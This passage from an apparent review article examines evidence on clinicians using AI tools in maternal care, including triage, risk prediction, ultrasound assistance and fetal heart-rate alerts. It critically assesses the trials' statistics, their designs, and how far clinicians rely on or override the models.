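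Among 9,183 test patients, the model found the pregnancy earlier than the codes alone in only about 4% of pregnancies. In those that later had complications, it found the pregnancy an average of 54 days after the start, compared with 76 days for the codes. Across all pregnancies, the model was one day earlier on average, which was not statistically significant. It also counted 5.6% of the non-pregnant women as pregnant. These women had often been billed for urine tests, blood samples and vaccinations, which can also be part of a routine check-up.

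The second model predicts whether a pregnant woman will develop gestational diabetes or gestational hypertension, meaning high blood sugar or high blood pressure that begins in pregnancy. The nurses chose these two conditions because they thought telephone support could help with them. The researchers trained and tested the model on the claims of 12,243 women, of whom 16.9% had gestational hypertension and 9.4% had gestational diabetes. The nurse sees the prediction beside the woman's medical history and decides whether to call.

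### Women the model never surfaced

The second model had an AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 76.8%, only slightly better than the roughly 73.6% it would have scored by predicting "no complication" for everyone. Among women with no history of either condition, the AUC was 0.67, lower than in any group with a history. One nurse said such a history was usually enough to make her call, so the model performed worst for the women about whom she most needed advice.

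The model also missed most of the women it was meant to find, with a false negative rate of 57.4%. It correctly predicted 37.6% of complications. Mozannar and colleagues do not explain the remaining 5%, which may be cases where it predicted the wrong one of the two conditions. The model never raised an alert for about 60% of the women who developed a complication, which the researchers attribute to sparse claims and late visits. Of the complications it did catch, it predicted 59.6% before the pregnancy had begun.

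They also audited the model by race.

| Recorded race | Had a complication | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting none | Complications caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.6% | 0.740 | 77.4% | 75.4% | 27.1% |
| Black | 44.0% | 0.787 | 68.1% | 56.0% | 36.6% |
| Other | 25.9% | 0.826 | 79.2% | 74.1% | 30.0% |

The model was least accurate for Black women, mostly because complications were so common among them. It ranked Black women by risk better than it ranked White women, caught a larger share of their complications and beat the trivial prediction by a wider margin. But Black women had so many more complications that the model would still miss about 279 complications per 1,000 Black women, compared with 179 per 1,000 White women. The insurer had race data for only about 53% of its members, so the true figures could differ.

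A nurse who reviews only the women the software surfaces cannot correct these misses. The share of cases she reaches is a product of two shares:

$$\text{cases contacted} = \text{cases the model surfaces} \times \text{proportion of those the nurse keeps}$$

Of 1,000 pregnant women like those in the study, 264 would develop a complication. If the model raises an alert for 40% of these 264, the nurse sees about 106 of them and does not see the other 158. She reaches all 106 if she makes no mistakes, but only 95, or 36% of the 264, if she wrongly dismisses one true case in ten. Her overrides can make the list more efficient by removing false alarms, but they can only lower the number of cases reached. An audit of the women she dismissed, like the one suggested in the previous section, would not find the 158 either.

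One remedy is to lower the threshold, which the expected-cost rule supports when the action is only a telephone call. Another is to have nurses review a random sample of the women the model did not flag. In the example, the model leaves at most 894 women unflagged, and at least 158 of them would develop a complication, so a sample of 50 should include about nine such women. The insurer also uses fixed clinical rules to find at-risk women, and these may identify some whom the model misses.

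### What the nurses did with the predictions

The researchers tested each model in a mock-up of the nurses' dashboard, using past patients. In the first study, one nurse judged whether 24 patients were pregnant, seeing the model's predictions for 12 of them. She identified five of the eight pregnant patients in each set of 12. Each set also included a woman whom the model had wrongly counted as pregnant, and the nurse recognised the mistake, which is a single case of appropriate override.

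In the second study, two nurses each judged 18 patients under three conditions: with no model, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus evidence. The evidence consisted of billing codes, coloured red if associated with complications and green if associated with their absence. The nurses said whether they would call each woman and which complication, if any, they expected her to develop. The table gives the number of patients whose outcomes they predicted correctly, and the number for whom their notes mentioned something beyond age, race and a history of diabetes or hypertension.

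| | No model | Prediction | Prediction and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1, correct | 10 (56%) | 13 (72%) | 12 (67%) |
| Nurse 2, correct | 6 (33%) | 10 (56%) | 12 (67%) |
| Nurse 1, notes with other facts | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Nurse 2, notes with other facts | 10 | 5 | 11 |

None of the gains in accuracy was statistically significant. With 18 patients, three more correct answers raise the score by 17 percentage points.

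The choice of patients also makes the gains hard to interpret. The researchers picked the 18 women so that the model was right about 12 of them, or 67%. A nurse who copied every prediction would therefore have scored 67%, which is what both nurses scored when they had the prediction and the evidence. The published results do not show how often either nurse disagreed with the model, so they may have weighed its advice carefully or simply followed it. The model was also right about eight of the 12 women in the sample who had a complication, a much higher rate than its 37.6% on the full test set.

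The notes suggest the display may have changed how the nurses worked. When they saw a prediction without evidence, both nurses recorded other risk factors for about half as many women as when they had no model. This could mean they looked less closely once they had an answer, which would be consistent with automation bias. The number rose again when they saw evidence that pointed them to particular codes. The small sample limits this finding too. A later section covers the wider research on explanations.

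Mozannar and colleagues draw firmer conclusions than these results allow. They write that the first model helps nurses identify pregnancies earlier, although the nurse found the same number with and without it. They also report that explanations slowed her down and delayed when she identified pregnancies. They write that showing the second model's prediction improves nurses' decisions about whom to call, but the reported gains are in predicting complications and could be due to chance. They also say such systems can guide care management to prevent complications, but neither study measured whether complications were prevented.

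The nurses' preference for the new dashboard has better support. Both said the highlighted codes helped them find relevant facts faster, and nurses reported no longer having to read through years of claims to work out whether a woman was pregnant. Any time saved could let a nurse phone more women, even if her judgement of each one stayed the same.

### Calls ranked by expected benefit in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages by telephone to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor. About 22% drop out within three months, so health workers call some of the women each week to encourage them to keep listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the software that chose whom to call. It went into use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers in a project that ended in summer 2025.

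SAHELI ranks women by how much a call should help, which avoids the problem with ranking by risk alone that the previous section described. It treats a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. From her age, income, education and similar facts, it estimates the chance that she will be engaged next week with a call and without one. It then computes a priority score, the Whittle index:

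$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

Here $s$ is the woman's current state, engaged or not, and $Q_\lambda$ is the long-run value of each choice when the planner earns a bonus $\lambda$ for every week without a call. The index is the smallest bonus that makes not calling her as good as calling her. The women with the highest indices get that week's calls.

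Suppose one woman has a 90% chance of dropping out whether or not anyone calls, and a call would cut another woman's chance from 50% to 20%. A risk score would rank the first woman higher, and SAHELI would rank the second higher.

The first field trial ran for seven weeks with 23,003 women. Calling women on SAHELI's list reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls (p = 0.044). Calling women in rotation reduced it by 5% (p = 0.74). The difference between SAHELI and rotation was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098).

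A second trial, with 9,000 women, compared two ways of training the model. The original method trained it to predict each woman's behaviour accurately, while the newer one trained it directly to choose the calls that would keep the most women listening. Calls chosen with the newer method prevented 31% of the loss of engagement seen in the group without calls, compared with 10% for the original method, which was much less than in the first trial. Verma and colleagues conclude that a somewhat less accurate model is worth having if it leads to better decisions.

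These trials measured listening rather than health, as *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) also points out. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tried to fill this gap with a trial of 34,453 women. Interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in completed 1,554 interviews with mothers after birth. About 31% of the intervention group were still taking calcium tablets, against 24% of the control group (p = 0.041). For iron tablets, the figures were 28% and 23%. Dasgupta and colleagues call this improvement significant, although its p-value of 0.098 is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. More women in the intervention group also knew their baby's birth weight. The survey had 23 questions, so chance alone could produce one or two low p-values.

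The comparison may also overstate the effect of the calls. In the intervention group, the researchers surveyed only women who had answered the health worker's call, and matched them with control women whom SAHELI would have ranked similarly. Women who answer such calls may be more likely to take their tablets anyway. An earlier study surveyed every woman on the call list, whether or not she answered, and could not establish an effect.

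SAHELI produced a new list each week and sent it automatically to an app on the health workers' phones. Verma and colleagues describe no step at which a worker could change the order, but people did shape the list through its rules. ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls, so each woman could get only one. In the trial of health behaviour, women who had not answered a recorded message in the previous four weeks were also left off the list. The results favour SAHELI's list over no calls and, less firmly, over a rota. None of the trials had a group in which health workers chose whom to call, so the results don't show how the list compares with a health worker's own judgement.

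### Messages sorted by urgency in Kenya

In Kenya, women start the conversation by texting questions to PROMPTS, a service run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health that also sends them advice. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, reports that the service had about 350,000 active users and received 1.1 million messages a month, many of them mixing English and Swahili. The model it describes has sorted these messages by urgency since June 2022.

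The model assigns each message a probability for each of 58 topics, such as bleeding or back pain. Experts have given every topic a risk score, and the message's urgency is the average of these scores weighted by the probabilities. Averaging can rank a vague message too low. If a message has a 30% chance of describing a symptom scored at 90 and a 70% chance of describing one scored at 10, its urgency is 34. A message that certainly describes a symptom scored at 40 would rank above it, although only the vague message might be an emergency.

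Helpdesk agents see the most urgent messages first. In early field tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the model was about 17% more accurate at identifying high-risk conditions and reduced the agents' workload by about 12%. According to Jacaranda's own figures, reported in Medical Xpress' *New AI tool helps provide better care to pregnant women in Kenya* (2023), an agent calls the sender of a flagged message within an hour, and 85% of these mothers go to hospital. The figures have no comparison group, so some of the mothers might have gone anyway. A Jacaranda director said that PROMPTS had reached 2 million mothers, according to an announcement from Penn State, whose researchers helped build the model.

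*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on PROMPTS. In this randomised trial of 6,139 women at 40 health facilities, researchers invited women at half of the facilities to join the service. These women did slightly better on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care and newborn care, by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations. The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs (p = 0.096), which is the outcome triage should affect most.

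That result is weak evidence against the sorting model. The trial tested the whole service. Its fieldwork ran from November 2021 to August 2022, so older software sorted the messages for most of that time. The trial also relied on surveys of the women, which cannot show whether agents followed the sorted order.

Agents can correct only some of the software's mistakes. Vatsa and colleagues report that PROMPTS answers roughly 86% of queries automatically and passes the rest to an agent. If the software classifies an emergency as a routine question, the woman may get an automatic reply that no agent has checked. Agents can reorder their queue, but they cannot help a woman whose message never enters it. The nurses in Philadelphia likewise cannot help a woman who is missing from their list.

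### Nurses who can correct both kinds of error

Noora Health, a non-profit in India, gives its nurses more freedom to correct the software. The nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. Software labels each message as an emergency or not, and nurses can report both false alarms and missed emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Noora introduced in June 2026. A language model picks out the symptoms in a message, and rules written by clinicians determine whether they amount to an emergency.

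On 427 test messages, the new version caught 81% of emergencies, while the old one caught 56.5%. One of its errors during development shows why it helps for a nurse to read the unflagged messages too. A pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The software detected severe hypertension but raised no alarm, because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk and she was enrolled under general health. A nurse who read the message could spot the danger at once, and a clinician could then widen the rule. Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch.

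By the time of the report, the new version had handled 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked about 5,100 of those flags (17.8%) as false alarms and did not report more missed emergencies than before. This is a record of how often nurses override such a system, which neither ARMMAN's trials nor Jacaranda's provide.

The record does not show whether the nurses were right. In the test, where clinicians had decided which messages were true emergencies, 38% of the flags were false alarms. That is more than twice the share that nurses marked in practice, so the nurses may have let many false alarms stand. But the test messages were unlike everyday ones, since 34% were emergencies, and the two clinicians who labelled them agreed on only 83%. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes when they correct the software. Noora is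 setting up a check on the accuracy of the overrides, and a planned randomised trial will measure how the whole WhatsApp service affects patients.

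## Sonographers given a model's estimate

A sonographer sees every woman who comes for a scan, whereas a nurse with a call list sees only the women the software selects. The sonographer also sees the same image the model reads, so she can correct its misses as well as its false alarms, provided she can tell when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether sonographers can do this with models that estimate a baby's age and models that look for abnormalities. They have also run trials of software that takes over the routine parts of a scan.

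### How a scan leads to a referral

*Application of artificial intelligence in diagnosis and management of fetal growth disorders* explains that sonographers assess growth from the width and circumference of the baby's head, the circumference of the abdomen and the length of the thigh bone. They compare these measurements with normal values for the baby's gestational age, which is counted from the first day of the mother's last period. A baby whose abdomen is average for 30 weeks is small for 33 weeks, so a clinic that mistakes a 30-week pregnancy for a 33-week one may call a healthy woman back for repeated scans. If it makes the opposite mistake, a small baby looks normal and nobody follows it up. Gestational age also helps determine where a woman should give birth, because a baby born at 31 weeks needs a hospital with intensive care for newborns and a baby born at 38 weeks usually doesn't.

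A suspected abnormality can lead to a referral at any size or age. The UK screening programme offers every pregnant woman a scan between 18 weeks and 20 weeks and 6 days to look for 11 specific conditions. The sonographer can then return the woman to routine care, book a repeat scan if she could not see something clearly, or refer her to a specialist. Many abnormalities go undetected at this scan. *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2025) cites, as the reason for its trial, figures showing that only 50.4% of British infants who need heart surgery had a diagnosis before birth.

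### Estimating age by eye

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. The images were spread fairly evenly between 13 and 42 weeks. The clinicians made their estimates in three stages, at least a day apart. They saw only the image in the first stage, the image and the model's estimate in the second, and both of these with an explanation in the third.

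The model gave its estimate as a range, usually two weeks wide. The explanation showed parts of the image next to similar-looking parts of scans from the model's training data, with heatmaps marking where they resembled each other. This was meant to copy how a clinician might reason that a baby is at 30 weeks because it looks like another 30-week baby she has seen.

| | Image alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
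|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Standard deviation between clinicians | 4.3 days | 6.6 days | 4.2 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Mean weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates cut the clinicians' mean error by about a third (p = 0.008). The further drop with explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model alone had a mean error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. Seeing the estimate closed 55% of the gap between their error and the model's, and seeing the explanation as well closed 65%. The meta-analysis described earlier found the same pattern in tasks where the AI was better than people. If anything, the experiment understated the model's advantage,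 because the 65 images happened to be hard ones. On the full dataset, the model's mean error was 7.7 days.

The main limitation is that the clinicians had to judge a baby's age from the appearance of its head, which they never do at work and are not trained to do. Sonographers normally measure the baby and look up the result. Nicolson and colleagues accept that there are no experts in this task. Someone who is wrong by more than three weeks on average has good reason to defer to a model, and the researchers were surprised that the clinicians did not defer more. A sonographer who had just measured the head herself would have better grounds for disagreeing, and the experiment cannot show how she would respond.

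Another weakness is that everyone saw the images alone first and with explanations last, so practice could account for part of the improvement. A group that repeated the task without advice would have shown how large that part was.

### Measuring reliance on a numerical estimate

The reliance level defined in the first section counts how often a person adopts advice that differs from her own recommendation. That works for a choice between admitting a woman and sending her home, but a sonographer who estimates an age can move part of the way towards the model. Weight of advice measures how far she moves:

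$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 214, and she settles on 210. She has moved 10 of the 14 days towards the model, so her weight of advice is 10/14, or 0.71, which was also the clinicians' average when they had explanations. A value of 0 means she kept her first answer, and 1 means she adopted the model's. A negative value means she moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means she went past it. Nicolson and colleagues left out images on which the first estimate was within a week of the model's, because the model gave two-week ranges and these first estimates already agreed with it.

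The averages of 0.65 and 0.71 probably overstate the model's influence. The clinicians gave their initial and final estimates on different days, and people who estimate by eye seldom give the same number twice. If a clinician's first estimate was far too high, her second would probably have been lower even without advice, and the formula would count that drop as the model's influence. Asking for both estimates in one sitting would reduce this error.

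Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the sonographer was right to change her estimate. To judge that, the researchers used the comparative standard from the first section. They counted a clinician as relying on the model if her estimate moved closer to the model's. Relying was appropriate if the model's error was smaller than the error in her initial estimate; otherwise, not relying was appropriate. The sonographer who moved from 200 days to 210 after the model estimated 214 did rely on it, but whether that was appropriate depends on the true value.

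| True age | Her initial error | Model's error | Her final error | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 days | 2 | 12 | 8 | Over-reliance |
| 206 days | 6 | 8 | 4 | Over-reliance |
| 214 days | 14 | 0 | 4 | Appropriate reliance |

If the true age is 206 days, her first estimate was too low and the model's was too high. Her final estimate is closer than either, yet it counts as over-reliance under the definition. If the true age is 214 days, her change counts as appropriate reliance, although she would have done better to adopt the model's estimate. The measure does not depend on how far she moves, so a shift of one day counts as much as a shift of 14.

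By this measure, the clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images with its estimate and 69.2% with the explanation, which was not a significant change (p = 0.3). In the final stage, under-reliance (ignoring a better estimate) was roughly twice as common as over-reliance (accepting a worse one).

### Differences between the ten clinicians

With or without explanations, two of the ten sonographers gave answers within the model's range for every image, and another agreed with the model on only about a third of the images. Explanations raised one sonographer's agreement from 49% to 98% and lowered another's from 97% to 69%.

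Six clinicians became more accurate when they saw explanations, and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a worsening of 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most said the explanations had increased her trust in the model. The other, who still disagreed with the model most of the time, said they showed her where to look. The clinician whose agreement dropped from 97% said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Her mean error rose by 4.4 days.

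Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, and those who didn't tended to get worse (r = −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that people knew when the explanations were helping them. The evidence is weak, because their supplement lists 47 factors that they tested against the change in error. Only three had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would be expected to produce two or three. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out such links.

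Explanations did not raise the clinicians' ratings of trust. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.30 to 3.00, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change was statistically significant. The clinicians' comfort with using such software to date pregnancies in their own practice fell from 4.30 before the experiment to 3.50 after it (p = 0.046). Their accuracy had nevertheless improved, so a clinician's enthusiasm for a model may be a poor guide to whether it makes her more accurate.

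### Right and wrong advice about a heart defect

An atrioventricular septal defect is a hole in the centre of the heart, where the walls between the chambers meet the valves. Babies with this defect often have a chromosomal disorder too. The UK screening scan detects about 69% of atrioventricular septal defects. *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's advice affected ten clinicians at a specialist heart centre. Five were sonographers, two consultant cardiologists and three trainee doctors.

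Each clinician classified 500 still images as normal or showing the defect. Each image appeared four times, in random order: alone, with the model's classification, with the classification and a confidence percentage, and with the classification, the percentage and a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the model. The table gives the clinicians' accuracy.

| | Image alone | Verdict | Verdict and confidence | Verdict, confidence and heatmap |
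|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 84.4% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Model correct | 86.5% | 90.8% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Model incorrect | 76.1% | 69.3% | 64.9% | 64.4% |

The last figure is probably a misprint for 66.4%, which would fit both its published confidence interval and the accuracy on all images. Either way, accuracy on the images the model got wrong was lower with a heatmap than with the verdict alone.

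The model classified 79.8% of the images correctly, fewer than the clinicians did, but clinicians who saw its prediction were more accurate than either the model or clinicians alone. Trainees gained most, improving from 77.7% to 81.0%, while consultants and sonographers improved from 87.3% to 88.8%. In the age experiment, by contrast, the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who saw its estimate were still less accurate than the model alone.

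The model caused some new mistakes despite the overall gain. In 1,000 such images, it would be right on about 798 and wrong on about 202. Its correct estimates would prevent about 34 of the clinicians' errors and its incorrect ones would cause about 14, for a net reduction of about 20. The clinicians were already less accurate on the images that the model got wrong, so it tended to mislead them where they most needed help.

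If correct and incorrect verdicts always changed accuracy by the amounts in the table, showing the verdict alone would improve overall accuracy as long as the model was right more than about 61% of the time. With the confidence percentage added, the model would have to be right about 76% of the time, because the percentage made sonographers more likely to follow wrong verdicts and didn't make correct ones more useful. The model's actual accuracy was 79.8%, only slightly above that threshold, so a hospital that added confidence scores could lose the benefit if the model performed a little worse on its own patients.

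Day and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made the model's verdicts look more credible, though they had expected it to help clinicians spot the model's mistakes. Some heatmaps exposed an error by highlighting an area outside the heart, but many highlighted the right part of the heart even when the verdict was wrong.

These results may not apply to screening. The clinicians judged single still images, whereas a sonographer sees a moving heart from several angles. The 500 images came from only 36 fetuses, so the 20,000 judgements provide less independent evidence than they would if each image came from a different fetus. The clinicians also knew that half of the images showed the defect. In a screening clinic almost every heart is normal, so if a model wrongly flagged 27% of normal images, as this one did, almost all of its alarms would be false. Sonographers might soon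 learn to ignore it, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit.

The gains were bigger in a larger experiment from July 2026. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 American physicians read 750 images twice, once with software that looks for eight abnormal findings and once without it. With the software, the physicians detected 88.5% of the findings instead of 54.2%, and their specificity rose from 80.7% to 87.9%. They also took 23 seconds per image instead of 40. Several of the researchers work for Sonio, the company that makes the software.

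Part of the gain may come from the study's design. The researchers did not tell the physicians which eight findings counted, and a physician reading unaided could report anything she noticed. The software displayed its result for each of the eight findings relevant to the image, so she could see what to look for as well as what it had found. Giving physicians a list of the eight findings without the software's results would have separated the two effects.

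Physicians followed the software in 70% of cases when it missed a finding and in 76% when it raised a false alarm, so most of its errors became theirs. Morisset and colleagues emphasise the cases in which physicians corrected the software, which they see as a synergy between people and AI. The figures do not show how many of the software's errors the physicians would have made without it. The number could be large, since they missed nearly half of all findings when they read unaided. The figures also need some caution because the article gives the share of false alarms that physicians rejected as 23%, 24% and 30% in different places.

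### Feedback on the image

A model can also help a sonographer take a better image. Growth measurements depend on image quality, because a slightly tilted view of the abdomen gives the wrong circumference. *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built in Denmark that checks whether an image shows the standard view needed for a measurement. It outlines the anatomical landmarks and explains its assessment by indicating which are present and how to improve the image.

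The researchers developed the model on 9,352 annotated images and evaluated it prospectively on 100 videos. It classified images with 96.3% accuracy and assessed their quality about as well as clinicians. Its outlines agreed with those of expert clinicians in 83.3% of cases, and its explanations agreed with theirs in 74.2%. A panel of clinicians rated the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases and the explanations in 75.0%. The model's scores also distinguished experienced clinicians from less experienced ones.

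A sonographer can check this kind of explanation more easily than a heatmap. If the explanation is that a landmark is missing, she can look for it, move the probe and see whether the picture improves. But about a quarter of the explanations did not match what an expert would have said, so she would sometimes adjust the probe unnecessarily. The evaluation measured how clinicians rated the feedback, but not whether it made their measurements more accurate or changed whom they referred.

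In Guizhou Province, China, 34 hospitals used an AI system that checks image quality. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, a review that describes the project, the share of first-trimester scans that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%. The project's researchers cautioned that nobody had yet linked better images to better outcomes for mothers and babies.

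### Trials of AI-assisted scanning

The PROMETHEUS trial tested software that automates the clerical work of the 20-week scan. In an ordinary scan, the sonographer repeatedly stops to freeze, save and measure images. The trial's software processed the scan video, saved images of 13 standard views and made the four growth measurements automatically. Only the sonographer looked for abnormalities.

Day and colleagues recruited 78 pregnant women at a London hospital and 58 sonographers. Twenty-six of the women were carrying a baby with known heart disease, but the sonographers did not know which ones. On each study day, two sonographers scanned the same women, and one of the two was randomly assigned to use the software.

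| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with heart disease detected | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| Healthy hearts correctly cleared | 52 of 52 (100%) | 48 of 52 (92.3%) |
| Median scan time | 11.4 minutes | 19.7 minutes |
| Median mental workload, out of 100 | 35.3 | 46.5 |

The time saving is the firmest result. Scans with the software were 9.3 minutes shorter on average (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 11.1), and writing the report took no longer. The accuracy result is much weaker, because the difference in detection is only one baby. The confidence interval runs from 18.9 percentage points worse with the software to 26.6 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to call the software non-inferior if it was unlikely to be more than 25 points worse, which is a generous margin for a test that already misses many babies.

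The abstract gives higher detection rates, 88.9% with the software and 81.5% without, because it includes malformations of any kind. In the scans with the software, the sonographers also suspected four abnormalities that did not exist, including two club feet and a cleft lip. Three of the four babies had heart disease, which put them in the affected group for this analysis, so the mistakes in their scans could not be counted as false positives.

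The software's measurements varied less from one scan to the next than the sonographers' did, but they also differed systematically from the sonographers', by nearly 5 mm on average for head circumference. The head grows by roughly a centimetre a week at this stage, so the difference equals about three days of growth. A clinic that switched to automatic measurement would need to correct for this difference before comparing new scans with old ones or with a standard growth chart.

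At the end of the scan, the software proposed one image for each view, and the sonographer could accept it or override it by picking one of eight alternatives. The article does not report how often sonographers picked an alternative, so it is unclear how closely they checked the software's choices. For some views, experts later rated the images from AI-assisted scans lower than those from manual scans. When the researchers applied better selection software to the same recordings, the gap closed for many of these views, because the recordings contained good images that the original software had not offered.

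Day and colleagues consider the trial reassuring about automation bias, and it is in one respect, because sonographers did not obviously stop looking for abnormalities when software took over the routine work. The trial did not test how they would respond to a wrong diagnosis, because the software never gave one. The sonographers also knew they might be scanning babies with malformations, and each scanned three women at most, so they were probably more alert than at the end of an ordinary clinic.

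*Artificial Intelligence as an Add‐On Instrument in Fetal Ultrasound* reports a survey of professionals in obstetric screening. Of those surveyed, 69% were positive about AI assistance, and there was strong consensus that the examiner should have the final say on referral. The software can also be used to give a second clinician a say. In *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence*, Day, Venturini and colleagues (2025) used the software to cut short clips of the heart from recordings from the same trial. Five heart specialists reviewed the clips from 48 babies, half of whom had heart disease, at a median of 3.75 minutes each.

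The researchers counted a baby as flagged if either the sonographer who did the manual scan or the specialist thought the heart was abnormal. Detection rose from 79.2% to 97.5%, but the share of healthy babies correctly cleared fell from 91.7% to 76.7%. Some fall was almost inevitable because this rule lets the second reviewer add referrals but not cancel them.

Whether finding more cases justifies the extra referrals depends on how rare the disease is. Suppose 100 babies in 10,000 have heart disease. At the rates in the study, the second review would find about 18 more of them and send about 1,485 more healthy babies for specialist scans, or roughly 80 for each extra case found. The real number could be quite different, since specialists who know that many of the babies are ill may be quicker to flag a doubtful heart. Under the expected-cost rule, 80 needless referrals are justified only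 if missing a case does at least 80 times as much harm as one needless referral. That is conceivable for a defect that needs surgery soon after birth, but harder to argue for a mild one.

A much larger trial, FRAIYA, now combines the two approaches. ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), a trial registry entry, describes a plan to recruit 9,566 women at five English hospitals. Recruitment began in April 2026 and should end in April 2027, and the trial has no results yet. Half of the women have an ordinary 20-week scan. The others have a scan with AI assistance and then an AI-supported second review. The researchers will compare how long the scans take and how many abnormalities they detect. They will also measure the number of referrals and repeat scans, and the share of referrals that prove correct.

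FRAIYA should estimate detection far more precisely than PROMETHEUS could, and in women attending routine screening. It cannot separate the effect of the assisted scan from that of the second review, because the same women receive both. It also excludes high-risk pregnancies, such as those already under the care of a fetal medicine specialist. The registry entry lists the accuracy of the detection software as an outcome, but not how often sonographers or reviewers reject its output.

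## Fetal heart rate alerts during labour

Software that reads the fetal heart trace has been tested in a larger randomised trial than any of the tools described so far. Between January 2010 and August 2013, 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland randomised 47,062 women in the INFANT trial. For half of them, a computer warned staff when the trace looked abnormal. Their babies did no better than those of the other women. The software may have misread the traces, staff may have responded badly to correct readings, or the trial may have missed a real benefit. Researchers still disagree about which explanation matters most.

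### What the trace records

The cardiotocograph (CTG) picks up the baby's heart rate through an ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen or an electrode on the baby's scalp. The midwife or obstetrician looks at the baseline rate, how much it varies, and any temporary rises (accelerations) or falls (decelerations). Contractions reduce blood flow to the placenta, so the timing of a deceleration matters. According to *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues, 2021), a deceleration that comes more than 20 seconds after a contraction is a sign of oxygen shortage, while one that coincides with a contraction is not.

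Readers have to judge by eye where a deceleration begins and whether the variability has fallen, often while they are busy with other tasks. *Cardiotocography and Clinical Risk Factors in Early Term Labor* points out that the guidelines give limited help because they rely on imprecise, static patterns. Experts disagree with one another about the same trace, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a public database of 552 traces labelled by three experts, who called 149 normal, 115 pathological and 275, about half, suspect, the uncertain category. Only 44 of the babies had a cord blood pH below 7.05, which researchers commonly use as a sign of serious oxygen shortage.

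A normal cardiotocography (CTG) trace reliably predicts a good outcome, but an abnormal one is only modestly correlated with a poor outcome, according to *Risk factors for a serious adverse outcome in neonates*. Even software that read every trace correctly would therefore be limited in how well it could identify babies in trouble. In trials that compared continuous CTG with listening to the heart at intervals, CTG halved the rate of seizures in newborn babies. The largest of those trials found no difference in deaths or cerebral palsy, and a pooled analysis found that CTG raised the odds of a caesarean by 63%.

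### From trace to coloured alert

K2 Medical Systems, a company that grew out of the University of Plymouth, made the software, which is also called INFANT. It runs on a bedside computer that displays the trace next to the woman's other labour records. The software measures the features a human reader would look for, and O'Sullivan and colleagues report that it interprets them with more than 400 rules. If the overall pattern looks abnormal, the screen shows an alert, which is blue for a mild abnormality, yellow for a moderate one and red for a severe one.

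After a red alert, staff have to decide whether it is right and, if it is, what to do. They might change the woman's position, reduce a drip that is strengthening her contractions, test the baby's blood, deliver the baby immediately or wait. The software doesn't recommend any of these actions, so staff cannot override it in the sense used in earlier sections.

Earlier results gave good reason to expect a benefit. The trial's protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), describes three studies in which the software analysed records of past labours and performed as well as expert obstetricians. In labours that had ended in stillbirth, it would have prompted action more than six hours earlier than the staff had acted, and more than two hours earlier than the experts.

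But those studies may have tested a more capable system. According to the protocol, the Plymouth group's tool used the woman's clinical history and offered advice on managing the labour. The version in the trial only displayed coloured alerts, leaving staff to consider the history and decide how to manage the labour.

### What happened to the babies

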